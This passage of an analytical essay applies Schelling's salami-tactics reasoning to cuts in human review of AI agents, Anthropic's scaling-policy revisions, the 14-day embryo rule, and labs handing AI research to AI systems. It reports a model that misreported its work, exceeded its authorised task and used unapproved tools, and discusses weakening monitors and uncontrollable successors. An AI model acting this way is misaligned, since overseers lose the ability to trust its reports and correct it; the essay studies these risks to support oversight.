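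She can commit herself more firmly by setting things up so that the line holds unless somebody acts. Schelling's military example is the trip-wire, and Altman thinks trip-wires are often the best way to deter small seizures. The American garrison in West Berlin could not have beaten the Soviet army, but an attack on it would have brought the United States into the fight. Deploying a trip-wire can provoke the other side, however. In the firm, the bank's cap on unreviewed payments does a similar job with less risk. If an exemption lapses every June unless the board renews it, the head of purchasing has to act to keep it.

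A line is easier to set before the first small step than after the tenth. Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which aims to keep someone from starting, from *compellence*, which aims to make someone act. "Stop where you are" is a clear demand, but "go back" doesn't specify how far. A manager who wants to undo ten months of cuts has to say which month to return to and justify that choice.

Reputation increases what is at stake in each slice. Suppose four other departments are watching, and each would take 3 slices of its own if the head of purchasing succeeded. Even at slice 18, when he has only 3 slices left to take, resisting him protects 15 slices at a loss of 5. Reputation can also help a defender who can't watch everything. Schelling suggests that a country with ambiguous commitments may benefit from a reputation for sometimes reacting when it didn't have to. For example, if the firm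 audits one exemption in ten at random, and a department caught stretching its exemption loses 12 units, a slice that would gain it 1 unit is not worth trying, because on average it would gain 0.9 and lose 1.2.

Defenders can also find ways to resist that do them less harm. In June 1945, French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans, and their leaders announced that they would treat any attempt to move them as a hostile act. Instead of sending soldiers, President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew, and it did. In the slice game, reducing what the defender loses by resisting from 5 to 2 makes resistance worthwhile up to the eighteenth slice instead of the fifteenth. Similarly, a firm that can suspend weekend payments in five minutes will probably do so after a breach, while a firm that can only cancel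 the agent's contract will hardly ever respond.

### When resistance may fail

The example has assumed that resistance always works. Suppose instead that the defender gets a single try that works half the time, and that he loses all the remaining slices if it fails. Resisting at slice *k* then saves 0.5 × (21 − *k*) slices on average, which is more than 5 only up to the tenth slice. If the chance of success is one in four, he breaks even by resisting at the first slice and loses by resisting at any later one.

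Whether he should still act at once depends on how that chance changes. If four months of collecting evidence would raise it from 0.5 to 0.9, resisting at the fifth slice is worth 0.9 × 16 − 5, or 9.4, compared with 5 at the first slice. Waiting is then better, provided he uses the time to collect the evidence.

The chance that resistance succeeds may also fall as the pusher gains ground. Altman thinks that Japan's opportunity to station troops on the disputed Senkaku Islands is gradually closing as China grows stronger. If the chance starts at 0.9 and drops by 0.075 with each slice, resistance is worth 13 at the first slice and is no longer worthwhile after the seventh. The chance of successfully resisting further delegation to AI can fall in the same way as the review team shrinks.

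### A firm that wants looser rules

Suppose a regulator requires a person to confirm every loan refusal made by an AI system. A lender asks to skip confirmation for loans below $1,000, then below $1,500, and later for existing customers. Each exemption affects only a few applicants, while denying one may put the regulator in court for months. The lender can also apply an exemption without asking, betting that the regulator won't order it to reopen thousands of decisions.

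The regulator could consider all such requests together once a year and compare their combined effect with the original rule. It could also make exemptions expire after twelve months, so that the lender would have to make its case again and the regulator could keep the original rule by doing nothing. Under either method, the lender could still get an exemption by making a good case for it.

### A rival state or laboratory

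Rivals have no court or board to settle what counts as a breach, and each may be advancing in small steps while it accuses the other. Suppose two laboratories agree that no AI system may start a training run without a person's approval. One of them lets its system restart runs that have crashed, then lets it change the settings when it restarts them, and eventually there is little difference between a restart and a new run. The other laboratory can't see any of this, and may suspect the first of having gone further than it has.

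Neither side will leave the agreement over a restarted run, so the agreement also needs smaller penalties, such as a right to an extra inspection. It should also say what happens after an "accident". A laboratory that really did make a mistake can stop the run and delete the result without much harm to its plans, so its willingness to do so is evidence of whether the mistake was real. Overestimating a rival's resolve is also an error. Schelling thought that Western governments strengthened the Soviet position by treating every Soviet ally as if it were Soviet soil.

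### An AI system that exceeds its scope

An AI agent can go beyond its authority without any plan to gain control, and the person in charge still loses control little by little. If training rewards finished tasks, the agent may learn to use whatever tool gets a task finished, including tools that nobody authorised.

OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, the intended successor to the model it had declared Critical. It planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Its own tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned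 to outside tools even when this could be unsafe. It gave up less often when a task became hard, but NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said these gains did not make up for the shortfall.

All three reports rely on what OpenAI told the *Wall Street Journal*, and none gives figures, so outsiders can't tell how often the model overstepped or how far short it fell. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its scope and letting it push through obstacles. That trade-off creates permanent pressure to relax the standard, because an agent that stops to ask at every obstacle isn't much use.

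The decision still shows the advantage of resisting early. If a job is going well, someone who notices that the agent has used one unapproved tool has little reason to stop it. A developer can see the same behaviour across thousands of tests and refuse once, before any user faces the choice. OpenAI says it will look for the cause and keep refining the model.

Misreporting is especially damaging because the slice game assumes that the defender sees every slice. If a reviewer notices only 30% of an agent's oversteps, the agent will have made more than three, on average, by the time she catches one. A firm can rely less on the agent's account by keeping logs that the agent can't edit and by enforcing permissions outside the agent. It should also count oversteps that had good results. Otherwise people will cite the first unauthorised payment that turns out well as a reason to authorise the next.

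### Schelling fences

The person advancing in small steps can also be one's own later self. The writer Scott Alexander imagines someone offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to kill. Gandhi would gladly take five and give the money away, since he would still be almost entirely peaceful. But after five pills he is slightly less peaceful than when he started, and he may be willing to take five more. His best plan may be to commit beforehand to stopping at five, perhaps by giving his most valued possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander uses the term *Schelling fence* for a focal point that someone has committed in advance to defend.

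A firm changes in a similar way when its managers grow more comfortable with the agent each time they cut review. In month 0, the managers could write their limit into a contract with an outside party, who would then enforce it, as the friend does.

Schelling fences have limits. The most recognisable stopping point may be a bad one. In the review example, full review and half review are both easy to remember, but both are worth 0, while the best stopping point is worth 12.5. A commitment also binds a later self who may know more. Gandhi's pills only make him worse, but a manager in month 30 may favour less review because she has two years of good evidence about the agent. Finally, a fence blocks only one route. The head of purchasing can keep to a 75% line and still raise the value of the payments that nobody reviews.

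A fence can also allow an exception, rather than stand at "none". Several European countries have banned Holocaust denial for decades while protecting most other speech, which suggests that an exception can become a recognised stopping point if it is narrow and old enough. A new exception has no such history, so whoever proposes one should expect to defend its limits for some years.

### Telling a push from an honest request

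Someone who wants one point less review and someone who wants no review at all make the same first request. The firm can learn more by asking where the requester wants to end up, and whether he would accept that as a cap for the next two years. An honest requester gives up little by agreeing. Other signs that someone is advancing in small steps are that each request follows the last approval rather than new evidence, that each falls just under the threshold for board approval, and that the department made the change before asking.

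None of these signs proves anything alone. Suppose one requester in five will keep pushing until someone stops him, and the other four will stop after this request. The figures for how often each kind of requester shows a sign are invented.

| Sign | Pushers who show it | Honest requesters who show it | Chance of a push after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 20% |
| Refuses a cap | 90% | 30% | 43% |
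| Also offers no evidence | 80% | 30% | 67% |
| Also acted before asking | 50% | 10% | 91% |

The calculation treats the signs as independent, although a badly organised department might well show all three. In the slice game, giving up one slice was worthwhile if the other side had more than a one-in-five chance of stopping, so the firm should resist only when it is more than 80% sure that it faces a push. It should therefore grant the request after seeing two of the signs and refuse after seeing the third. Granting one request to find out more makes sense only if the firm will refuse the next one.

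People often have motives for pushing that a concession won't satisfy. The Dickey Center's notice lists image, domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers among the motives for seizing territory. The head of purchasing may likewise be trying to impress the chief executive. If so, an extra point of exemption won't stop him from asking for more, and the firm would do better to change what it rewards him for.

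## Changing a line without abandoning it

A firm can also go wrong by keeping its line. The payments firm stops at 75% review because it estimates that removing *n* points of review costs 0.02*n*² units a year. Suppose two years of records show that the coefficient is really 0.01. The best stopping point is then 50%, and a firm that stays at 75% gives up 6.25 units a year. It ought to move the line, but the head of purchasing, who wants no review at all, would ask for the same move and cite the same records.

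Four questions help to tell a justified revision from a slide:

- Did the firm state its reason for moving before anyone was pressing it to move?
- Has someone assessed the total change from the baseline?
- Do the people who gain from the move also decide on it?
- Can the firm undo the move?

Suppose the firm wrote down in month 0 that it would consider 50% review if audits put the cost figure below 0.012 for a full year. A manager who cites that rule in month 24 did not invent a reason to get the result they wanted. A new reason can also be a good one, since people learn things that nobody could have foreseen, but someone without a stake in the answer should check it. A bad answer to any of the questions doesn't prove that the move is wrong, but the firm should then demand more evidence from whoever proposes it.

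### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978. Six years later, a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a limit on embryo research (Bristows, *Human embryo research*), and Parliament made it law in 1990. The rule bans growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, or after the primitive streak appears if that happens sooner (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, *The 14-day rule for embryo research*, 2025). The primitive streak is the first visible sign of the body's long axis.

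The limit is therefore close to a biological event, but Warnock defended the number mainly on the grounds that people could apply it. She said that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records", according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*. She also denied that the committee had chosen the number arbitrarily.

The limit has lasted for more than three decades, but the Nuffield Council on Bioethics points out that until recently nobody could keep an embryo alive in culture for 14 days, so the rule did not restrict research. In 2016 two teams reported growing embryos for 12 to 13 days. Laboratories now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it. The rule has been seriously tested for only about ten years.

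Pressure to change the 14-day limit followed. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed growing embryos past 14 days from its list of prohibited research and called for public discussion before such research is allowed. In 2023 the Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a limit of 28 days. In November 2024 the British regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), recommended that the government also extend the limit to 28 days (Progress Educational Trust, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). The Nuffield Council has since run its own review to inform Parliament. As of mid-2026 the limit was still 14 days.

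Supporters of an extension expect to learn more about miscarriage and congenital disorders. Progress Educational Trust, a charity that campaigns for the change, adds that the limit discourages researchers from projects that would only approach 14 days. Among opponents, the HFEA describes some who oppose all embryo research and others who accept the present rule but want scientists to study the first 14 days more thoroughly before anyone extends it. Another objection is the fear Bernard Williams described, that one extension will lead to another.

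Whether that fear is justified depends partly on the reason for the change. Supporters call days 14 to 28 a "black box", because researchers can study later stages with tissue that women donate after ending a pregnancy. That reason applies only up to about 28 days, so it doesn't support a move to 40. The bioethicist in BioEdge's report argues instead that technology and knowledge have advanced in forty years, which will be just as good a reason to go past 28 days once someone can grow embryos for that long. Another proposal that BioEdge reports would make 28 days "an inflexible barrier", but no Parliament can stop a later one from changing the law.

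The proposal does fairly well on the four questions. Its weak point is that the case for moving the limit became urgent only when the limit began to restrict research, but the proposal has had a lot of outside scrutiny since then. *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension*, in BBC Science Focus, describes an exercise in which 70 members of the public spent 15 hours on the subject, including meetings with scientists, ethicists and people who had donated embryos. Most favoured some extension or modification of the limit. Seventy people can't represent a whole country, but they had time to hear the arguments.

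The total change is easy to see because Parliament has never extended the limit. Going from 14 days to 28 would double both the current limit and the original one from 1990. Researchers would gain from the extension, but Parliament decides. It could also restore the old limit later, though for someone who thinks a 20-day-old embryo has moral standing, that would not undo the harm to the embryos already used. The procedure is slow. Ten years after embryos first came close to the limit, British scientists still can't study the days beyond it, and patients may be waiting for treatments as a result.

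### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, which are sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes that version as stating that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

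Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed stricter security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February and dropped that general pledge. Anthropic now promises to delay development in only two situations, and both involve a "highly capable" model, one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one:

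- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards match theirs.

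Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic must then publish a report on the risks. If Anthropic justifies going ahead by pointing to the risks that rivals pose anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, must approve the report.

In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high, and a long laboratory trial left the question open. It also said that the American government had turned towards competitiveness and that a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards.

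Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have badly damaged the company while doing the public little good, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed them. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. But a line is defective if reporting a breach hurts the people who report it, because breaches then become harder to find.

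Critics replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong took the change as a broken promise. One wrote that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another claimed that people had made career decisions based on the pledge, and Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific examples. A third pointed to financial interests, and Karnofsky has one through his marriage to Anthropic's president.

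In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the website of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say their initially negative view became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They note that Anthropic has not lowered any safeguard already in place, but worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will weaken theirs without adding anything like the new risk reports.

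### How far the pledge moved in total

Anthropic publishes a list of changes with each new version, and the policy requires it to record the differences from the previous one. That is the comparison between month 40 and month 39. Williams and Freund's account makes it possible to compare the versions with the first:

| Version | When Anthropic might go ahead without the safeguards it thought necessary |
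|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | If another developer was passing a threshold, or about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Whenever it lacked a clear lead, unless all its close competitors had strong safeguards |

The step in 2024 was large, and in the 2025 text the exception is still in a footnote. Version 3.0 makes that exception the general rule, but a reader who compares it only with the main text of its predecessor sees only that a firm pledge has disappeared.

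Other changes also loosened the policy. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the list of insiders those safeguards had to protect against. A forum post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, accused it of loosening its commitments when Claude 4 Opus came out. But Anthropic also tightened the policy. It added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, and its new reports cover some models that it uses only internally.

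The rewrite does less well on the four questions than the embryo proposal. Anthropic had said since 2023 that the conduct of others might release it from its commitment, so part of its reason was on record. However, it acted before that situation arose, and says so. Karnofsky defends the timing by arguing that a last-minute change would have taught other developers to drop commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. He has a point, but he also reports that the company's leadership saw a reasonable probability of models reaching the higher thresholds within two years, so the company could already see the pressure coming.

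The worst answer is to the question of who decides. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. According to Slashdot's summary of a *TIME* report, the chief executive and the board approved this change unanimously. All of them run a company that would lose business by pausing. Anthropic could restore the old text in a day, but regaining the trust of people who had relied on it would be harder.

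Anthropic made the main change openly and all at once, so this was not a slide in the usual sense. But the change removed a line in some cases rather than just moving it. A 28-day rule would still require researchers to stop on a certain day, whereas Anthropic is no longer obliged to stop when a careless competitor is close behind, whatever it learns about its own model.

Anthropic has since revised the policy three times (Anthropic 2026). In April it stated that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and clarified that the doubling in its research threshold refers to overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Overall progress is probably harder to double, because it also depends on chips. Later that month it gave the Trust power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it revised its threshold for new chemical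 and biological weapons. Its later promise to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones is a small unilateral limit of the older kind.

### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

The payments firm should put expiry dates on its exemptions but not on the limit itself, because a limit that needs renewing will lapse when everyone is busy. However, departments find it hard to plan around exemptions that may end. If the firm has 40 exemptions and the board needs an hour for each, renewing them takes a working week, and the board will soon start approving them in a batch.

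Scheduled reviews catch lines that have become outdated. The British embryo law has no review schedule, and Parliament has updated it only once in 35 years, according to PoliticsHome. But every review is also an opportunity to loosen the line. If each review has a 10% chance of loosening it without justification, a firm that reviews every year has a 65% chance of at least one unjustified loosening in ten years, compared with 19% for a firm that reviews every five years. The second firm will also take longer to correct a misplaced line. Tying reviews to changes in the AI can work better than setting them by date. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic retested when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one it had fully tested, or after six months of other improvements.

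### A larger majority to loosen

A firm can require more votes to loosen a limit than to tighten it. Suppose a board has nine members who vote independently. Each has a 50% chance of supporting a cut in review in a doubtful case and an 80% chance in a good case.

| Strength of the case | Chance of passing with 5 votes | Chance of passing with 7 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 50% | 9% |
| Good | 98% | 74% |

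The higher requirement stops most doubtful cuts, but it also blocks about a quarter of the good ones. It can also discourage tightening, because a manager who would gladly try stricter review for six months may refuse if ending the trial takes seven votes. The firm can solve that by letting trials of stricter rules end automatically. Under Anthropic's policy, its board can loosen a commitment by the same procedure it uses to tighten one.

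### Making the next step prove itself

Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic activated stricter safeguards under this rule in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky reports that more than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The safeguards may have been unnecessary, which is the usual drawback of putting the burden of proof on those who want to take the next step.

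The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose the payments firm will stop reviewing a type of payment only when it is 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand contain a serious error. It must then review about 3,000 payments in a row without finding a serious error. For routine electricity bills, that may take a month. For payments to new foreign suppliers, at 40 a month, it takes more than six years. Such payments are probably riskier, so the delay is mostly desirable, but the firm will also keep reviewing some safe types for a long time because they are rare.

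### A cap on change per year

Suppose the firm may cut review by at most five percentage points in any year. If it makes each cut in January, it reaches 75% review in the fifth year. With the original cost figure of 0.02, its gains over the five years are 4.5, 8, 10.5, 12 and 12.5 units, or 47.5 in total. Going straight to 75% would have earned 62.5, so the cap reduces the total gain by 15 units, but it gives the firm time to see what each cut does before making the next.

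A yearly cap slows a slide without stopping it. At five points a year, the firm still ends all review after twenty years, instead of a little over eight under the original schedule. Managers may also treat the cap as an allowance and use all of it every year. The firm therefore needs a second limit on the total change since month 0, which it can raise only by a separate decision.

### Barriers to the following step

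A constitutional right is a barrier of this kind, and Volokh argues that it can make a moderate first step easier to accept. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk*, he warns that a barrier in one direction can start a slope in the other, because a right can change people's attitudes. A right to own guns that makes registration acceptable today might later lead judges or voters to abolish registration. Similarly, if the payments firm declares that a person must always be able to stop a payment, its staff may eventually conclude that a person should approve every payment.

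In *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* (The Volokh Conspiracy), Volokh names two other tools. First, courts can be lenient when a law treats similar cases differently, so that a legislature can take a first step without having to extend it to everyone. The firm could likewise rule that one department's exemption gives no other department a claim to one. This is somewhat unfair, and the departments left out will complain. The second tool is the package deal, though Volokh asks whether such deals can last when nothing entrenches them, since a later legislature may undo them.

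A firm can make its review limit harder to abandon by signing a contract with an outside party. When the payments firm cuts review from 75% to 50%, it could sign a three-year contract under which its bank refuses to process payments if the reviewed share falls below 50%. The firm would still be free to go back to 75%. The cost of the contract depends on how wrong the firm's estimates are. If the true cost figure is 0.005, the firm should have removed all review, and the contract costs it 12.5 units a year while it lasts. If the true figure is 0.02 and the firm would otherwise have slid to no review, the contract saves it 100 units a year.

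## A worked case: handing AI research over to AI systems

AI laboratories are now delegating the work of building the next AI system, which has much more at stake than paying suppliers. The far end of this chain is *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. No laboratory claims to have reached it. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, warns that rare faults in today's models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it does not yet know how to reach that point safely. A critic of the payments agent has to show that the end of the chain is bad, but here the companies delegating the work concede that it would be unsafe today.

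### The chain in the laboratories' own figures

| What changed | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Agents' running time in OpenAI's research organisation | Less than people's working time, before June 2026 | 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday, mid-August 2026 |

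The rows measure different things, so they don't form one curve. For merged code, Anthropic counts the lines in production that it can attribute to Claude. It calls this count conservative because its records have gaps and some of the other lines are auto-generated. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Both figures measure who wrote the code, so they count a line the same whether the engineer specified the change and read it closely, which gives up little control, or asked for a result and skimmed the code, which gives up a lot.

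The 26% is closer to a measure of who decides. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic rates each kind of task from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work Anthropic measured is at AL3 or above, and none is at AL5.

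According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records, sorted into 542 categories. Claude researched how staff carry out each task, and a separate Claude assigned the levels. Anthropic has therefore given Claude part of the job of measuring how much work it hands to Claude. The 26% figure could still be right, but an outsider should rate a sample before anyone relies on it.

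In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace.

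Checking belongs in the table too, although the laboratories give no starting date or earlier value for it. Claude now reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they are merged. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor screened every action before the agent took it. Another automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person.

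### What people still do

People at OpenAI set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. Very little of the text its agents produce is high-level planning, but this is weak evidence that people do the planning, because a decision about which experiment to run can fit in one sentence. Better evidence is that a researcher stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

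To test research judgement, Anthropic chose 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a detour, and asked models what they would do next. A Claude judge preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model, Mythos Preview, to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. On 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If one decision in five is a detour, the judge would prefer the model's suggestion about 29% of the time overall. So people still seem to be better at choosing the next step, though this result depends on Claude's judgement.

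The project in which Anthropic's agents did much better than two human researchers has a similar limit. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

### Whether research has doubled in speed

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded two. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative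 than "less than two".

METR had access to the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A broader study followed on 5 November, after METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Drawing on benchmark scores for unreleased models and about 15 interviews, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). That is the main estimate. Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models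 gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it.

Whether these figures put Anthropic over its line depends on how much of the speedup we credit to AI. At 1.9 times the old pace, the increase is 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that, the pace without AI would be 1.18, and AI multiplied it by about 1.6, which is short of a doubling. At 2.8 times the old pace, the same calculation gives about 2.1. METR's estimates are therefore consistent with either answer, and its staff may not all interpret them the same way. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

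The comparison also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's policy defines a "highly capable" model relative to the pace of progress from 2018 to 2024, while METR compares the present with a later period. If progress in that later period was 1.3 times as fast as in 2018 to 2024, METR's figure of 1.9 becomes about 2.5 on the older baseline.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the question. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a serious reason, but the public still can't check the conclusion.

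### Which steps changed who decides

Letting Claude write most of the code did not by itself shift many decisions to it, as long as engineers specified the work and read the result. The change from "collaborates" to "leads" did shift decisions, because Claude now chooses the method for a quarter of the work. A supervisor who sees only the prompt and the outcome has formal authority over the method, but Claude has most of the real authority.

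Changes in who does the checking matter most. A person who reviews a change to the training code might object to a bad one. If Claude both writes and reviews the change, the same blind spot can make it miss the problem twice. Anthropic found in its own analysis that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public website. People had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is valuable as an extra check, but it would still have missed the other two-thirds.

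An independence claim such as "people were in control in February, and no month since has changed that" is especially weak here, because Claude's leading share rose by about 25 points in six months, or about four points a month. Steps this large can be examined one at a time, and the laboratories could publish the evidence for each.

### Costs that the laboratories leave out

The benefits are easy to count. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. On a test of making training code run faster, the speedup Anthropic's models achieved rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in under a year.

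Some measures of the benefits are too high. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR, however, estimates that progress only doubled. In May, METR had warned that Anthropic's earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

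The laboratories don't publish how much attention their researchers give to checking agents' work. Suppose an OpenAI researcher spends two hours a day on it. That allowed 15 minutes for each hour of agent work when agents ran for as many hours as people worked, but it allows less than five at 3.1 agent workdays per human workday. Each new agent takes only a little attention from the others, so no single launch looks like a cut in supervision.

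Staff also describe losing touch with the work. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing. A third missed the small favours that colleagues used to ask of each other. These are anecdotes, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them, but they suggest that the work would be difficult to take back, a problem that no measure of output would show.

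The largest possible harm would come from a laboratory training a successor it can't control. The damage would fall on everyone else too, while the laboratory would keep most of the profit from building it early. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a number for this risk when describing how much faster it now works.

### Which mechanisms have evidence behind them

Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which cites Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit its overall pace. This creates pressure to cut review even if people value it as much as before. Suppose a change takes eight hours to write and two to review. Halving the review time saves one hour out of ten, or 10%. If Claude writes the change in 15 minutes, halving the review time saves one hour out of two and a quarter, or 44%. Anthropic has documented the bottleneck and introduced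 the automated reviewer, but it hasn't shown that the bottleneck led to less human review.

Competition is easier to document as a motive than as a cause. Amodei called for the industry to slow down during the same weeks that METR found his company had sped up. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, reported that Anthropic was also planning to sell shares to the public within the month. Anthropic says that without a global agreement, companies have to make safety decisions under competitive pressure, but a firm could say this sincerely and still use it as an excuse.

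The evidence for lost practice is the weakest. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Fewer researchers now ask for help on a main internal support channel. Researchers may be losing the ability to solve such problems, or they may be getting faster answers from agents. A laboratory could find out by asking a few experienced researchers each quarter to debug a failed training run without AI and recording how long they take.

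### What one laboratory's refusal would change

Anthropic argues that a pause by one laboratory would change who leads without creating the wider process that a slowdown needs. Anthropic would itself lose from such a pause, but the argument has some force. Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 30% chance of building a successor that nobody can control. The chance that at least one does so is 83%, and it is still 76% if one laboratory drops out. If a binding rule halves the risk at all five, it falls to 56%. These probabilities are invented, and real laboratories are not independent, since one laboratory's refusal could shame rivals into caution or send customers to them.

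A restriction inside one laboratory can leak in the same way. After OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on its Astra model in August, researchers' use of computing power for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2% in a week. Use for other classes of model rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall and implies that total use dropped by only about 2%. The restriction did little to slow the research, though it may still have made the work safer, which was its purpose.

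A laboratory can refuse one dangerous step without pausing altogether. If it insists that people approve every change to the systems that monitor its agents, it removes a risk from its own operations whatever its rivals do. It probably loses little speed, because such changes should be rare compared with changes to ordinary code. Competition is therefore a much better excuse for continuing to automate research than for automating this approval.

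### Where a line could go

| Candidate line | Precision | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the speed of research | Low, because it needs an estimate of progress without AI | Choose a favourable baseline or benchmark |
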